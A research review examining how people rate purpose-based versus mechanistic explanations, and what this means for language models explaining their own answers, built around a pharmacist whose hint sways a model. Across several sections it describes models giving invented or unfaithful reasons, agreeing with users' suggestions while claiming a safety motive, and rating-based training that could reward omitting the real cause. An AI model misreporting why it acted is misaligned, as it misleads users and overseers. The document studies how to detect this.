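None of the experiments tested whether a purpose makes people overlook a false mechanism. In the first two, participants assumed that everything they read was true, and only the amount of detail varied. In the fifth, the purposes were false but were not paired with competing mechanisms. Someone who cares less about mechanistic detail will probably also check it less carefully, but that is an inference. Liquin and Lombrozo also leave open whether the attenuation effect occurs for artifacts and intentional behaviour, the two categories that a language model's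 answers most resemble.

### Deliberate and accidental causes

*Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) provides some evidence about intentional behaviour. In one story, Alice wants to hear music and throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. While the ball is in the air, Bob starts to pull out the power cord. Carol, who also wants music, steps on the cord to stop him, and the music starts. It would not have started without both Alice and Carol, but only Alice set off a chain of physical contact that reached the button.

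The 64 participants rated how appropriate it was to say that each person caused the music to start. They gave Alice and Carol similar ratings when both acted deliberately. When Alice lost control of the ball and Carol stepped on the cord by accident, they rated Alice significantly higher. A purpose seems to have made people care less about how a cause was physically connected to its effect.

In a second experiment, with 239 people, Alice and Carol wanted music and planned to act, but the thought of it made them so nervous that Alice lost the ball and Carol stumbled onto the cord. They had the same intentions as before, but they no longer acted in order to start the music. On a six-point scale, ratings for the person in Alice's role and the person in Carol's differed by 0.35 when they carried out their plans normally and by 0.86 when nervousness caused what they did. The larger gap came mainly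 from another story, about an order for office supplies, so it may depend on the details of the case.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, describe a similar result for an invented shrimp whose diet makes it reflect ultraviolet light. One of its foods had no direct physical link to the reflection, but people were more willing to call it a cause when they learned that the shrimp had evolved to eat it because reflecting the light regulates temperature. People don't blame or praise a shrimp for what it eats, so this effect probably doesn't come from judgments about responsibility.

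These participants still cared whether the outcome depended on what someone did when they read about a purpose. Lombrozo argues that thinking in terms of purposes preserves this concern but reduces interest in the physical connection. For the pharmacist, "without your hint I would have chosen B" describes what the answer depended on, whereas an account of the network's internal activity describes the connection. If Lombrozo's finding carries over, stating a purpose should make the account of internal activity lose more of its value to the pharmacist than the sentence about the hint.

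### The illusion of explanatory depth

Raters may also fail to notice that a mechanism is missing. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower. They had overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

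People may overestimate their understanding partly because they confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) had some people explain why they do everyday things, such as getting dressed, and others explain how. Those who explained why then overestimated their understanding of how things work by more, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. Psychologists often cite this as evidence that thinking about what things do hides gaps in people's knowledge of how they work.

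The illusion itself is well supported, but later work has weakened the evidence that thinking about functions enlarges it. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found a clear illusion in three studies with 607 people in total, but it was unrelated to how abstractly people thought, which the "why" questions were supposed to encourage. They also examined the significant p-values from six studies by Alter and colleagues. Real effects tend to produce many very small p-values. The six studies did not show that pattern, so Körner and colleagues concluded that they lacked evidential value.

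There is stronger evidence that thinking about mechanisms lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Students who saw pictures of the whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7, while those who saw the parts exposed rated it at 4.22. Seeing unfamiliar parts may simply have made some students realize how little they knew. In a second experiment, 381 students saw no pictures, and some answered true-or-false questions about the mechanisms or functions of unrelated things before rating each device. Average ratings were 4.84 after questions about mechanisms, 5.10 after questions about functions and 5.11 with no questions.

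Questions about mechanisms lowered students' confidence a little, while questions about functions made no difference to it. Zemla and Corral suggest that people may judge their understanding by function unless prompted otherwise, though they warn against reading much into the lack of a difference. The mechanism questions were also harder, which could itself have lowered students' confidence.

Zemla and Corral also describe a study of political policies in which people's ratings of their own understanding fell after they explained how a policy worked, but not after they listed reasons for it. A pharmacist who reads "to keep the patient safe" may likewise not notice that they don't know how the model arrived at its answer. Raters might notice this gap more easily if they had to write down what in the request led to the answer before scoring the explanation. None of these studies tried that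 with explanations from a language model.

### Functions as a shortcut

Paying less attention to mechanism can be sensible. In an example Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow from Dennett, someone who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can work out that pressing certain buttons will make it sound in the morning, without knowing anything about its circuits. Alarm clocks can work in very different ways inside, so knowing the function is often more useful than knowing the mechanism of any particular clock.

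They also quote William James's comparison between Romeo and iron filings, which makes the same point as the driver who takes another road home. Romeo finds a way round any wall between him and Juliet, whereas filings press against a card that separates them from a magnet. On this view, people who ignore mechanistic detail after learning a purpose are dropping information they no longer need.

This defence of ignoring the mechanism works only if the purpose is real. In the medicine case, the model behaves more like the filings, drawn to the hint as they are to the magnet, so the pharmacist needs to consider the mechanism.

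Dennett's shortcut also assumes that the clock works as designed. People often want an explanation of a model's answer because they aren't sure the model is working properly, so they can't make that assumption.

### Two explanations of the painkiller answer

Suppose a rater compares two explanations of why the model chose painkiller A. The first is "I chose A because of what you wrote." The second is "I chose A because you wrote 'probably A?', and without those words I would have chosen B." The experiment with Anne and Beth suggests that most raters would prefer the second, which is more detailed and more useful. It also suggests that raters would still prefer the second, but by a smaller margin, if both explanations also began "To keep the patient safe".

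A weaker preference gives a reward model less to learn from. With enough comparisons, it could still learn to favour the detail, but small preferences for other qualities, such as brevity or a confident tone, could more easily outweigh that preference. Training would then reward the language model less for mentioning the hint, even though no rater had objected to it.

A rater might also have to choose between "I chose A to keep the patient safe" and "I chose A because you suggested it." Liquin and Lombrozo did not test this comparison, because the two explanations in each of their pairs either both had a function or both lacked one. Their results on fit suggest that raters would find the safety explanation convincing, because A doesn't raise the risk of bleeding and so looks like a drug someone would choose for safety. "To save you time" is no less true, but it fits the choice less well and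 should be less convincing.

In this case the good fit reflects the pharmacist's knowledge of drugs. Pharmacists usually suggest safe ones, so a model that simply agrees with them will usually appear to have chosen its answers for safety. Raters would see a poor fit mainly when the pharmacist's suggestion was wrong.

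## How people rate purpose explanations of machine behaviour

Gyevnar and colleagues studied a case closer to a decision-making machine than invented animals or stereo buttons. They asked people to explain what a car did in traffic and asked others to rate the explanations. Raters gave higher scores to explanations that seemed to contain more about the car's goals. But when people were asked about the car's goal, their explanations scored no higher than when they were asked what had influenced the car.

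### Explaining a blue car

In the first study, 54 American adults each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic from above and wrote about what a blue car did. In one scene, the car slows down for a right turn because a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The researchers told participants where the car was heading and gave them four prompts. Participants had to give a description, explain why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal" (the purpose prompt), explain how the scene influenced the car (the mechanistic prompt), and suggest changes to the scene that would make the car act differently (the counterfactual prompt).

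Many people mentioned purposes even though the prompt did not ask for them. Of the 361 descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". The researchers' list of phrases also included "have to" and "need to", which do not always express a purpose, so the figure is rough.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 382 other Americans to rate the 986 explanations that answered the other three prompts. Each rater watched one scene, without learning where the car was heading, and read 13 explanations of it. They scored how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these three scores to measure quality. Raters also scored how well each explanation let them judge when to trust the car. The researchers have published the explanations and ratings as the HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions) dataset.

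Answers to the purpose prompt scored an estimated 0.09 higher on quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and answers to the mechanistic prompt scored 0.10 higher (0.05 to 0.14). For trust, both differences were 0.04, and the interval for purpose included zero. These effects are small and nearly equal, so they give no reason to think that people prefer purpose explanations of a car's behaviour to mechanistic ones.

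The counterfactual prompt may also have been at a disadvantage, because it asked how the car could have acted differently rather than why it acted as it did. One person answered, "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking." This answers the prompt but does little to explain why the car stopped, and raters gave it an average of 2.13 out of 5.

Counterfactual explanations did better in an experiment by Celar and Byrne, which Gyevnar and colleagues describe. In it, an algorithm judged whether someone had drunk too much alcohol to drive. People were more satisfied when told that three units would have left the person under the limit than when told that five units had put them over it. Drawing on Dennett's intentional stance, Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a car in traffic as an agent with goals, and so want more than a condition that would have changed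 the result. The difference in prompts could also explain some of the contrast.

### Goals as a predictor of quality

Gyevnar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people like explanations by purpose best for autonomous driving. They base this on a separate analysis of what raters thought each explanation was about. Raters had scored how much it was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, how much it was about other road users' actions, and how much it was about the road layout or traffic laws. The researchers counted the last two as mechanistic content.

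They used these scores, along with others such as the number of causes an explanation mentioned, to predict ratings of quality and trust. To find out which score mattered most, they left out one at a time and compared the resulting models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Each model lacked one score, so the complexity penalty, 2k, was the same for all of them, and the differences in AIC reflect how well they fitted the ratings.

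| Score left out | AIC for quality | AIC for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, desires or intentions | 14262 | 14712 |
| Road layout or traffic laws | 14139 | 14633 |
| Other road users' actions | 14108 | 14577 |

Leaving out the score for goals worsened predictions of quality the most, by 123 points more than leaving out the score for road layout. Statisticians often treat a gap of ten as strong evidence, so the score for goals clearly helped predict quality more than either mechanistic score did.

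However, this comparison favours purpose. The model had only one direct measure of purpose, the score for goals, but two mechanistic scores, for road layout and other road users, so it could still use one when the other was left out. Comparing purpose with mechanism as a whole would require leaving out both mechanistic scores together, and Gyevnar and colleagues left them out one at a time.

Mentioning goals also may not have caused the high ratings. The same person scored an explanation's goal content and its quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have scored it higher on both. People who wrote about goals may also have written better explanations in other ways. Gyevnar and colleagues found that goal content predicted quality even among answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts, so the prompt can't be the whole reason, but these other two possibilities remain.

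### Explanations that mix purpose and mechanism

The two results are easier to reconcile given what people wrote. Raters judged that 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) contained at least two kinds of content. One answer to the mechanistic prompt cited the influence of two waiting pedestrians and added that the car stopped, "allowing them to cross". That answer scored 4.78 out of 5. An answer to the purpose prompt that cited traffic laws and the pedestrians' safety scored 4.8. The prompts changed the emphasis, but either could produce an explanation that included both a cause and a goal.

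Gyevnar and colleagues defend the mixture on the grounds that people explain behaviour this way. That is a good reason for a designer to include goals in a car's explanations, but it doesn't show whether raters would accept a goal in place of a cause. That question would matter if training led a language model to stop mentioning the pharmacist's hint.

Longer explanations also received higher ratings, and an explanation that gives both a cause and a goal is usually longer than one that gives only one of them. Length cannot explain the lower ratings for counterfactual answers, which were the longest, at about 25 words on average. The other two prompts also kept their advantages when the researchers controlled for length.

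### Self-driving and ordinary cars

The researchers told half of the people who wrote explanations that the blue car was self-driving, and told the other half only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations or to how much raters thought the explanations mentioned goals. Gyevnar and colleagues infer that people are happy to explain a self-driving car's behaviour by its beliefs, desires and intentions.

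The questions for raters, though, always described the car as self-driving, so the result shows that people write similar explanations for both kinds of car, but not that raters would score the same explanation equally for a human driver and a machine. *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior* provides some evidence on this. Participants saw images of cars with or without a driver and judged how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible causal explanations of it were. They judged the two kinds of car similarly on the whole, but agreed with each other considerably less about the driverless ones.

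Raters in the HEADD study saw only the car's behaviour and knew nothing about any software controlling it. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew more about the software might prefer other explanations, and that driving is unusually familiar. In a warehouse or a computer network, goals might be harder to guess. Anyone who sees a car stop at a crossing and pedestrians walk across can tell that the stated purpose fits, but a pharmacist who reads one answer from a language model has far less behaviour to check a purpose against.

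Gyevnar and colleagues also explain how a company could abuse people's preference for purpose explanations. After an accident, the company could describe what its car wanted and intended, as if the car were a human driver, and so draw attention away from the people who designed it.

### Human-like reasons for a robot's moves

People can like a machine's stated reasons even when those reasons played no part in its decisions. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a system that explained moves in the arcade game Frogger as a human player might. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and used 225 of their comments to write rules for generating similar sentences. They then trained a neural network to generate such sentences from a move and the game states before and after it. The network had no information about how the game-playing agent had chosen the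 move.

The researchers called the results rationalizations and acknowledged that they need not match the agent's decision process. They counted a sentence as accurate if it matched the kind of comment their rules would produce for the same situation, and between 69% and 80% of sentences did, depending on the map. This measures how well a comment suits the situation, much like structure-function fit, but it does not measure faithfulness.

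In a second experiment, 53 adults imagined that they were stuck inside a protective dome and needed robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that did the task the same way and differed only in what they communicated. One gave rationalizations, such as needing to wait patiently for a break in the obstacles. Another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed only the numerical values it used to compare moves. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot significantly above both the one that announced its moves (p = 0.006) and the one that displayed numbers (p < 0.001).

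Participants wrote that they liked knowing why the robot acted, and one said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". A few preferred the plainer robot because the rationalizing one talked too much. The researchers introduced the robots only as A, B and C, so participants couldn't tell from the names that one was rationalizing.

In this experiment, people preferred invented reasons to accurate reports. But neither of the other robots gave a reason, and the numbers would mean little to most people, so we cannot tell whether participants would have liked a true and readable reason just as much, such as "I moved right because the square ahead had a low score". The rationalizing robot was also more talkative and playful, and some participants liked it for that. Ehsan and colleagues hoped to find out later how inaccurate rationalizations could become before people lost confidence in the robot,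 a question closer to the problem of false purposes.

### Beliefs and desires in explanations of robots

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle have argued that robots should explain themselves much as Ehsan's did, but with reasons that match what the robot does. In 2017 they proposed that robots cite beliefs and desires, because people use these to explain each other's actions. In 2019 they analysed the explanations people gave, in their own words, for robots' behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf cite the 2019 work in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same concepts they use for humans.

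On this account, people explain accidents by causes and intentional actions by reasons. If a robot drops a cup, they might say its grip was weak. If it puts the cup in the sink, they might say it wanted to clear the table or thought the cup was empty. Only the desire to clear the table is a purpose, so evidence that people explain robots by reasons does not always show that they explain them by purposes.

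People may also talk this way without believing that robots have minds. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) notes that de Graaf and Malle (2019) did not explicitly aim to find out whether people think robots' mental states are real, though Datteri considers their results relevant to that question.

*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions? (2024)* describes experiments in which de Graaf and Malle asked people how intentional, desirable and surprising various behaviours were. People judged some behaviours the same way whether a robot or a human performed them, but others differently.

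Some evidence also suggests that people do not generally prefer mental explanations of robots. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, participants looked at photographs of the humanoid robot iCub and judged whether a mentalistic or a mechanistic explanation of its behaviour was more likely. They leaned somewhat towards the mechanistic ones. However, they were judging which explanation was more likely, not which they preferred, and people may enjoy hearing about a robot's aims while doubting that it has any.

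People sometimes explain a robot's behaviour by mental states it arguably lacks, such as beliefs about other minds. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tried to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. About 19% explained Pepper's behaviour by its belief that the person was deceiving it. These participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. Thellman and de Graaf take this as a sign that mistaken ideas about a robot's mind can affect how people deal with it.

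The explanations people expect from robots can be as mixed as those they write for cars. In one example from *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations (2025)*, a robot says it hung up the wet washing instead of using the tumble dryer, "to save money". This gives a purpose and contrasts the robot's choice with an alternative.

In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk Psychological Attribution*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) describe a way to separate these kinds of content. In their platform, a simulated robot behaves the same way each time while a language model words the explanation in terms of mental states, purposes or mechanisms, so an experimenter can attribute differences in people's reactions to the wording. A similar test of explanations for a language model's answers would need to keep both the answer and its cause fixed. For example, all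 raters could see the answer "A", caused by the hint "probably A?", and each could read one of two explanations of similar length, one citing the patient's safety and the other citing the hint.

### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether explanations helped raters predict what the car would do, and they warn that satisfaction can differ from usefulness. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found such a difference with explanations of advice about food. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three-quarters of the time.

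The AI explained its advice either by showing four photographs of meals it treated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. Among the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. But when the advice was wrong, participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% of the time with ingredients. When the advice was right, results were similar with both explanations.

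Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decisions, which forced them to study its explanations, and 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people making their own decisions found the lists tiring to check, so these participants followed the advice and perhaps also assumed that an AI that required more thought was more competent.

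The study shows that a developer cannot assume that the explanation people prefer will help them notice errors. It does not show that people who like purposes make worse decisions, because neither kind of explanation gave a purpose. The reversal also raises a problem for training on ratings, because paid raters and pharmacists might prefer different explanations. A rater has to attend closely to the explanations, like the people who predicted the AI's decisions, whereas a pharmacist with a patient waiting mainly wants to choose a drug. Neither preference need match what would help the pharmacist catch a mistake.

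Misleading explanations can also raise trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Working out an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. The researchers trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman with different rewards, so they knew each agent's goal. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. A fourth lost points for as long as it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

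The 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation. For each kind, they answered four questions about which goal an agent was pursuing, and guessing would get 25% of them right. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how easy the goal was to identify and how well they understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
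| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next move in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Image of what most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants were most accurate with the video and also rated it highest. But they said they understood the description of the next move almost as well, even though they did little better than guessing with it. They rated the reward forecast lowest but were second most accurate with it, mainly because a forecast of negative rewards made it easy to identify the agent that was trying to die. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their ratings of ease or understanding.

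Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. People who had read a description of the next move and felt very confident about the goal were right in only 20.8% of 48 answers. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and each answered only four questions about each kind of explanation, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies with differently trained agents that also found high confidence alongside poor performance.

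None of the explanations included the agent's goal, because that would have given away the answer. A true statement of the goal would have been more useful than any of them. A false one would have led people to the wrong answer, and they might still have rated it highly for ease. Some false goals would be easier to believe than others. Given only the agent's next move, participants chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to think the agents were trying to stay alive or eat dots, as a sensible player would, but they say this needs more research.

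## When an explanation by purpose is accurate

Towers and colleagues could mark guesses about a game-playing agent's goal as right or wrong because they had chosen the rewards that trained it. Nobody has comparable correct answers for checking a language model's explanation that it chose a drug "to keep the patient safe". To check that explanation, we first need to know what would make it true.

### Wright's condition

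Explanations by purpose seem to get time backwards because they explain something by a later effect. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, describe an early reply from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. On their view, "Aristotle crossed the road to get to the other side" is shorthand for saying that he crossed because he intended to get there, and that intention came before the crossing. This works for people's actions, but it can't explain why "eyes are for seeing" makes sense to someone who thinks nobody designed eyes.

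Larry Wright's 1976 book *Teleological Explanations* offered a condition that covers both cases. A purpose F explains a thing or action X if and only if:

1. F is a consequence of X, and
2. X is there because it results in F.

Eyes let animals see, and animals have eyes because their ancestors' eyes let them see, so seeing meets both parts of Wright's analysis. He called this kind of causal history a consequence etiology. Deliberate design produces one, but so do natural selection and operant conditioning, in which rewards make a behaviour more common.

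The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics, including Christopher Boorse, have criticized the condition as too broad. In one of Boorse's examples, a hose leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist who would have fixed it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its purpose.

Robert Cummins (1975) rejected the appeal to history. On his view, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the larger system. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps the body deliver oxygen, however hearts came to exist. Critics object that this also lets body parts have functions in causing disease. It also leaves no room for malfunction, since a heart that cannot pump enough blood lacks the function.

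Cummins's account suits someone who asks what a model's answers do for a pharmacy. If the answers help protect patients, that is their function there, regardless of what produced them. But "I chose A to keep the patient safe" is a claim about why the model gave the answer, so the history behind the answer matters.

### The enlarged caves

Lombrozo and Carey tested whether ordinary people apply Wright's condition. In one of their stories, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and the tourists prefer caves large enough to echo. The story had three versions:

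- Intended: Sally enlarges all the caves so that they echo more loudly.
- Unintended but causal: Sally notices that larger caves are popular, without realising that the echo is the reason, and enlarges all of them.
- Accidental: Sally enlarges the caves by mistake while reinforcing them, and the tourists love the result.

In the second version Sally never thinks about echoes, but she would not have enlarged the caves if larger caves didn't echo. The echo therefore meets Wright's condition in the first two versions but not in the third.

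In the first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three stories of this kind, about things such as caves, satellite dishes and cats' ears. They judged whether several answers to a "why" question were true and addressed the question. One answer to "Why are Sally's caves large?" was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." Participants accepted purpose explanations like this one 86% of the time when the function was intended, 50% when it played an unintended causal role and 17% when it was accidental. The results did not differ detectably between stories about artifacts, animals and natural features.

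Larger caves produce echoes in all three versions, so people who rejected this answer after the accident were rejecting a true statement because it explained nothing.

The other four experiments examined why participants accepted the unintended functions only half the time. Participants might have missed the functions' causal role, so in the second experiment Lombrozo and Carey asked 32 people about it directly. One story was about Fred, who breeds gophers with pointy claws because they sell well, unaware that customers like how the claws damage weeds. Participants agreed 81% of the time that Fred would probably not have made this choice if the claws did no damage, but they accepted the purpose explanation only 53% of the time, so most people who rejected it had understood the story.

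The third experiment showed that people don't require an intention. Participants accepted purpose explanations for animals' features 94% of the time when the features came from natural selection and 78% when they came from deliberate breeding, a difference that could be due to chance. Lombrozo and Carey suspected that people wanted the process to follow a familiar pattern. In the fourth experiment, acceptance was 58% among people who read one story about Fred and 81% among people who first read two others in which he made similar choices. Repeating stories about accidents had no such effect. In the fifth, people who accepted a purpose explanation rated a similar new story as more plausible than those who rejected the explanation did (6.23 out of 7 against 5.50), but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test.

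Lombrozo and Carey explain these results with a proposal they call Explanation for Export. On this view, explanations serve to give people information they can use to predict and change things in new cases. A forest fire started by an unattended campfire also needs oxygen, but people cite the campfire because not every forest has one. Likewise, a function that mattered once, through an unusual chain of events, does little to help people predict what will happen elsewhere.

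The experiments show that people apply a causal test to purposes when they can see the history. Readers of a model's self-explanation usually can't see it, so they have to judge by other signs, such as how well the purpose fits the answer. This may be why participants in Liquin and Lombrozo's last experiment, who had no histories to read, accepted about half of the false purposes, while those in Lombrozo and Carey's study accepted only 17% of the accidental ones. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

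### Three histories of one answer

When a model says "I did X in order to Y", at least three different histories could have produced the sentence. Suppose three models each recommend painkiller A for the patient on a blood thinner and add "to keep the patient safe".

The first model has a represented goal, meaning that something inside it stands for the patient's safety and helps determine the answer. It infers that B could cause bleeding and picks A for that reason. The explanation is true as a pharmacist would naturally understand it.

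The second model answers A whenever the notes mention a blood thinner, without weighing anything else about the patient. It acquired this habit in training, when its developers rewarded it for recommending A to people on blood thinners because this protected them from bleeding. Patient safety explains why the model has the habit, much as seeing explains why animals have eyes, so the purpose meets Wright's condition. But a pharmacist would be wrong to conclude that the model considered this particular patient, because it would also recommend A to someone whose liver disease made A unsafe.

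The third model answered A because the pharmacist wrote "probably A?". Safety played no part, so the explanation is false. The answer may still have a different kind of purpose. If training strengthened the model's habit of going along with suggestions because raters liked being agreed with, then "to agree with you" meets Wright's condition even though the model represents no such goal.

Training on ratings makes the second history harder to establish. If the raters rewarded answers that sounded safe, without knowing what happened to any patient, then the habit exists because of its effect on raters, and "to sound safe" is a more accurate purpose than "to keep the patient safe". To support the claim about safety, a developer would have to show that safety itself affected the rewards, for example because experts had checked each recommendation against the patient's notes.

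### Changing the goal

A simple test for a represented goal is to change only the goal and see whether the output changes. The pharmacist could send the same patient's notes and the same hint, "probably A?", but ask which drug is cheaper, for a price list. If B is cheaper, a model that had chosen A for the patient's sake should now answer B, while a model that follows the hint will still answer A.

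Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed a related test that guarantees the outcome instead of replacing the goal. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it is a side effect.

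More exactly, an agent intends an outcome o with action a if another action a′ would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause o too. Ward and colleagues refine this definition for agents with several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. They also give a version based only on behaviour, in which the agent intended the outcome if Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′), where Γ(M) is what the agent does in situation M and M′ is the same situation with the outcome fixed. They prove that this version agrees with the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences if the agent always acts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

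That last assumption affects how to run the painkiller test. Suppose the pharmacist adds that the patient will take another medicine that removes B's risk of bleeding. A model that chooses drugs for their safety might keep answering A, because A is still as safe as B. The pharmacist should also give the model a reason to switch, such as B being the better painkiller.

The table shows what each of the three models would do in idealised form.

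| Change to the request | Goal of safety | Habit of choosing A | Follows the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| Remove "probably A?" | A | A | B |
| Add severe liver disease | B | A | A |
| Remove the bleeding risk and make B the better painkiller | B | A | A |
| Ask for the cheaper drug, B | B | A | A |

No single row distinguishes all three models, but the second and third rows together do. The table cannot show whether the habit came from rewards for safety, because that depends on how the model was trained. A developer could investigate this by training a second copy with rewards that don't depend on safety and checking whether the habit still appears.

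In the game CoinRun, an agent learned a habit that looked like a goal. Researchers trained it to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end as before. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin, although training had favoured moving right because that got coins. An agent trained with coins in varied places did go for the coin wherever it was.

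*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent, roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. To test the painkiller model this way, one could tell it that a fault in the ordering system swaps the two drugs, so ordering "A" delivers B. A model acting for the patient's safety should then order "B" to get A.

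Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Someone with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 advised them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the person added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the person medical attention.

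Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was about, or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Because a change in wording can do more than guarantee an outcome, researchers need control sentences that mention the same things without guaranteeing anything.

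An unchanged answer can also mislead. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting? (2026)* describes tests in which researchers changed one fact about a risky decision and compared models' reasons with their choices. When the researchers made harm more probable, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The model may have mentioned a fact that had no influence on it, or the increase may have counted against going ahead but been too small to change the decision. Testing larger changes, or measuring how strongly the model leans towards each option, would help distinguish these possibilities.

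Passing the test shows that a goal influences the output, but not where the goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms (2026)* argues that even experiments finding a causal mechanism for a model's deception have not established that the deceptive objective is the model's own. A pharmacist usually doesn't need to know where the goal came from. The explanation "to keep the patient safe" is accurate even if the goal of safety came from an instruction in the prompt, as long as that goal determined the answer.

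### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have recently begun to measure how far language models' actions depend on goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices average 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75.

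To estimate R*, the researchers tested each ability separately. Models could measure a block's height as often as they liked, but each measurement was imprecise. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights to build something than when its whole task was to find a height. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't, and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

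Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed on at least some tasks. They all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are little evidence about current models. But because goal-directedness is a matter of degree, an explanation like "I measured the blocks in order to build the tallest tower" can be partly true, when the goal guides the model's actions but the model doesn't do its best to achieve it.

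Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move one step at a time through grids of open squares and walls to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, as expected if it was heading for the goal and not just repeating certain moves.

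The researchers then added a key. The model always fetched the key when it needed it to open a door. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. "I went left to reach the goal" would therefore be true of most, but not all, of its moves.

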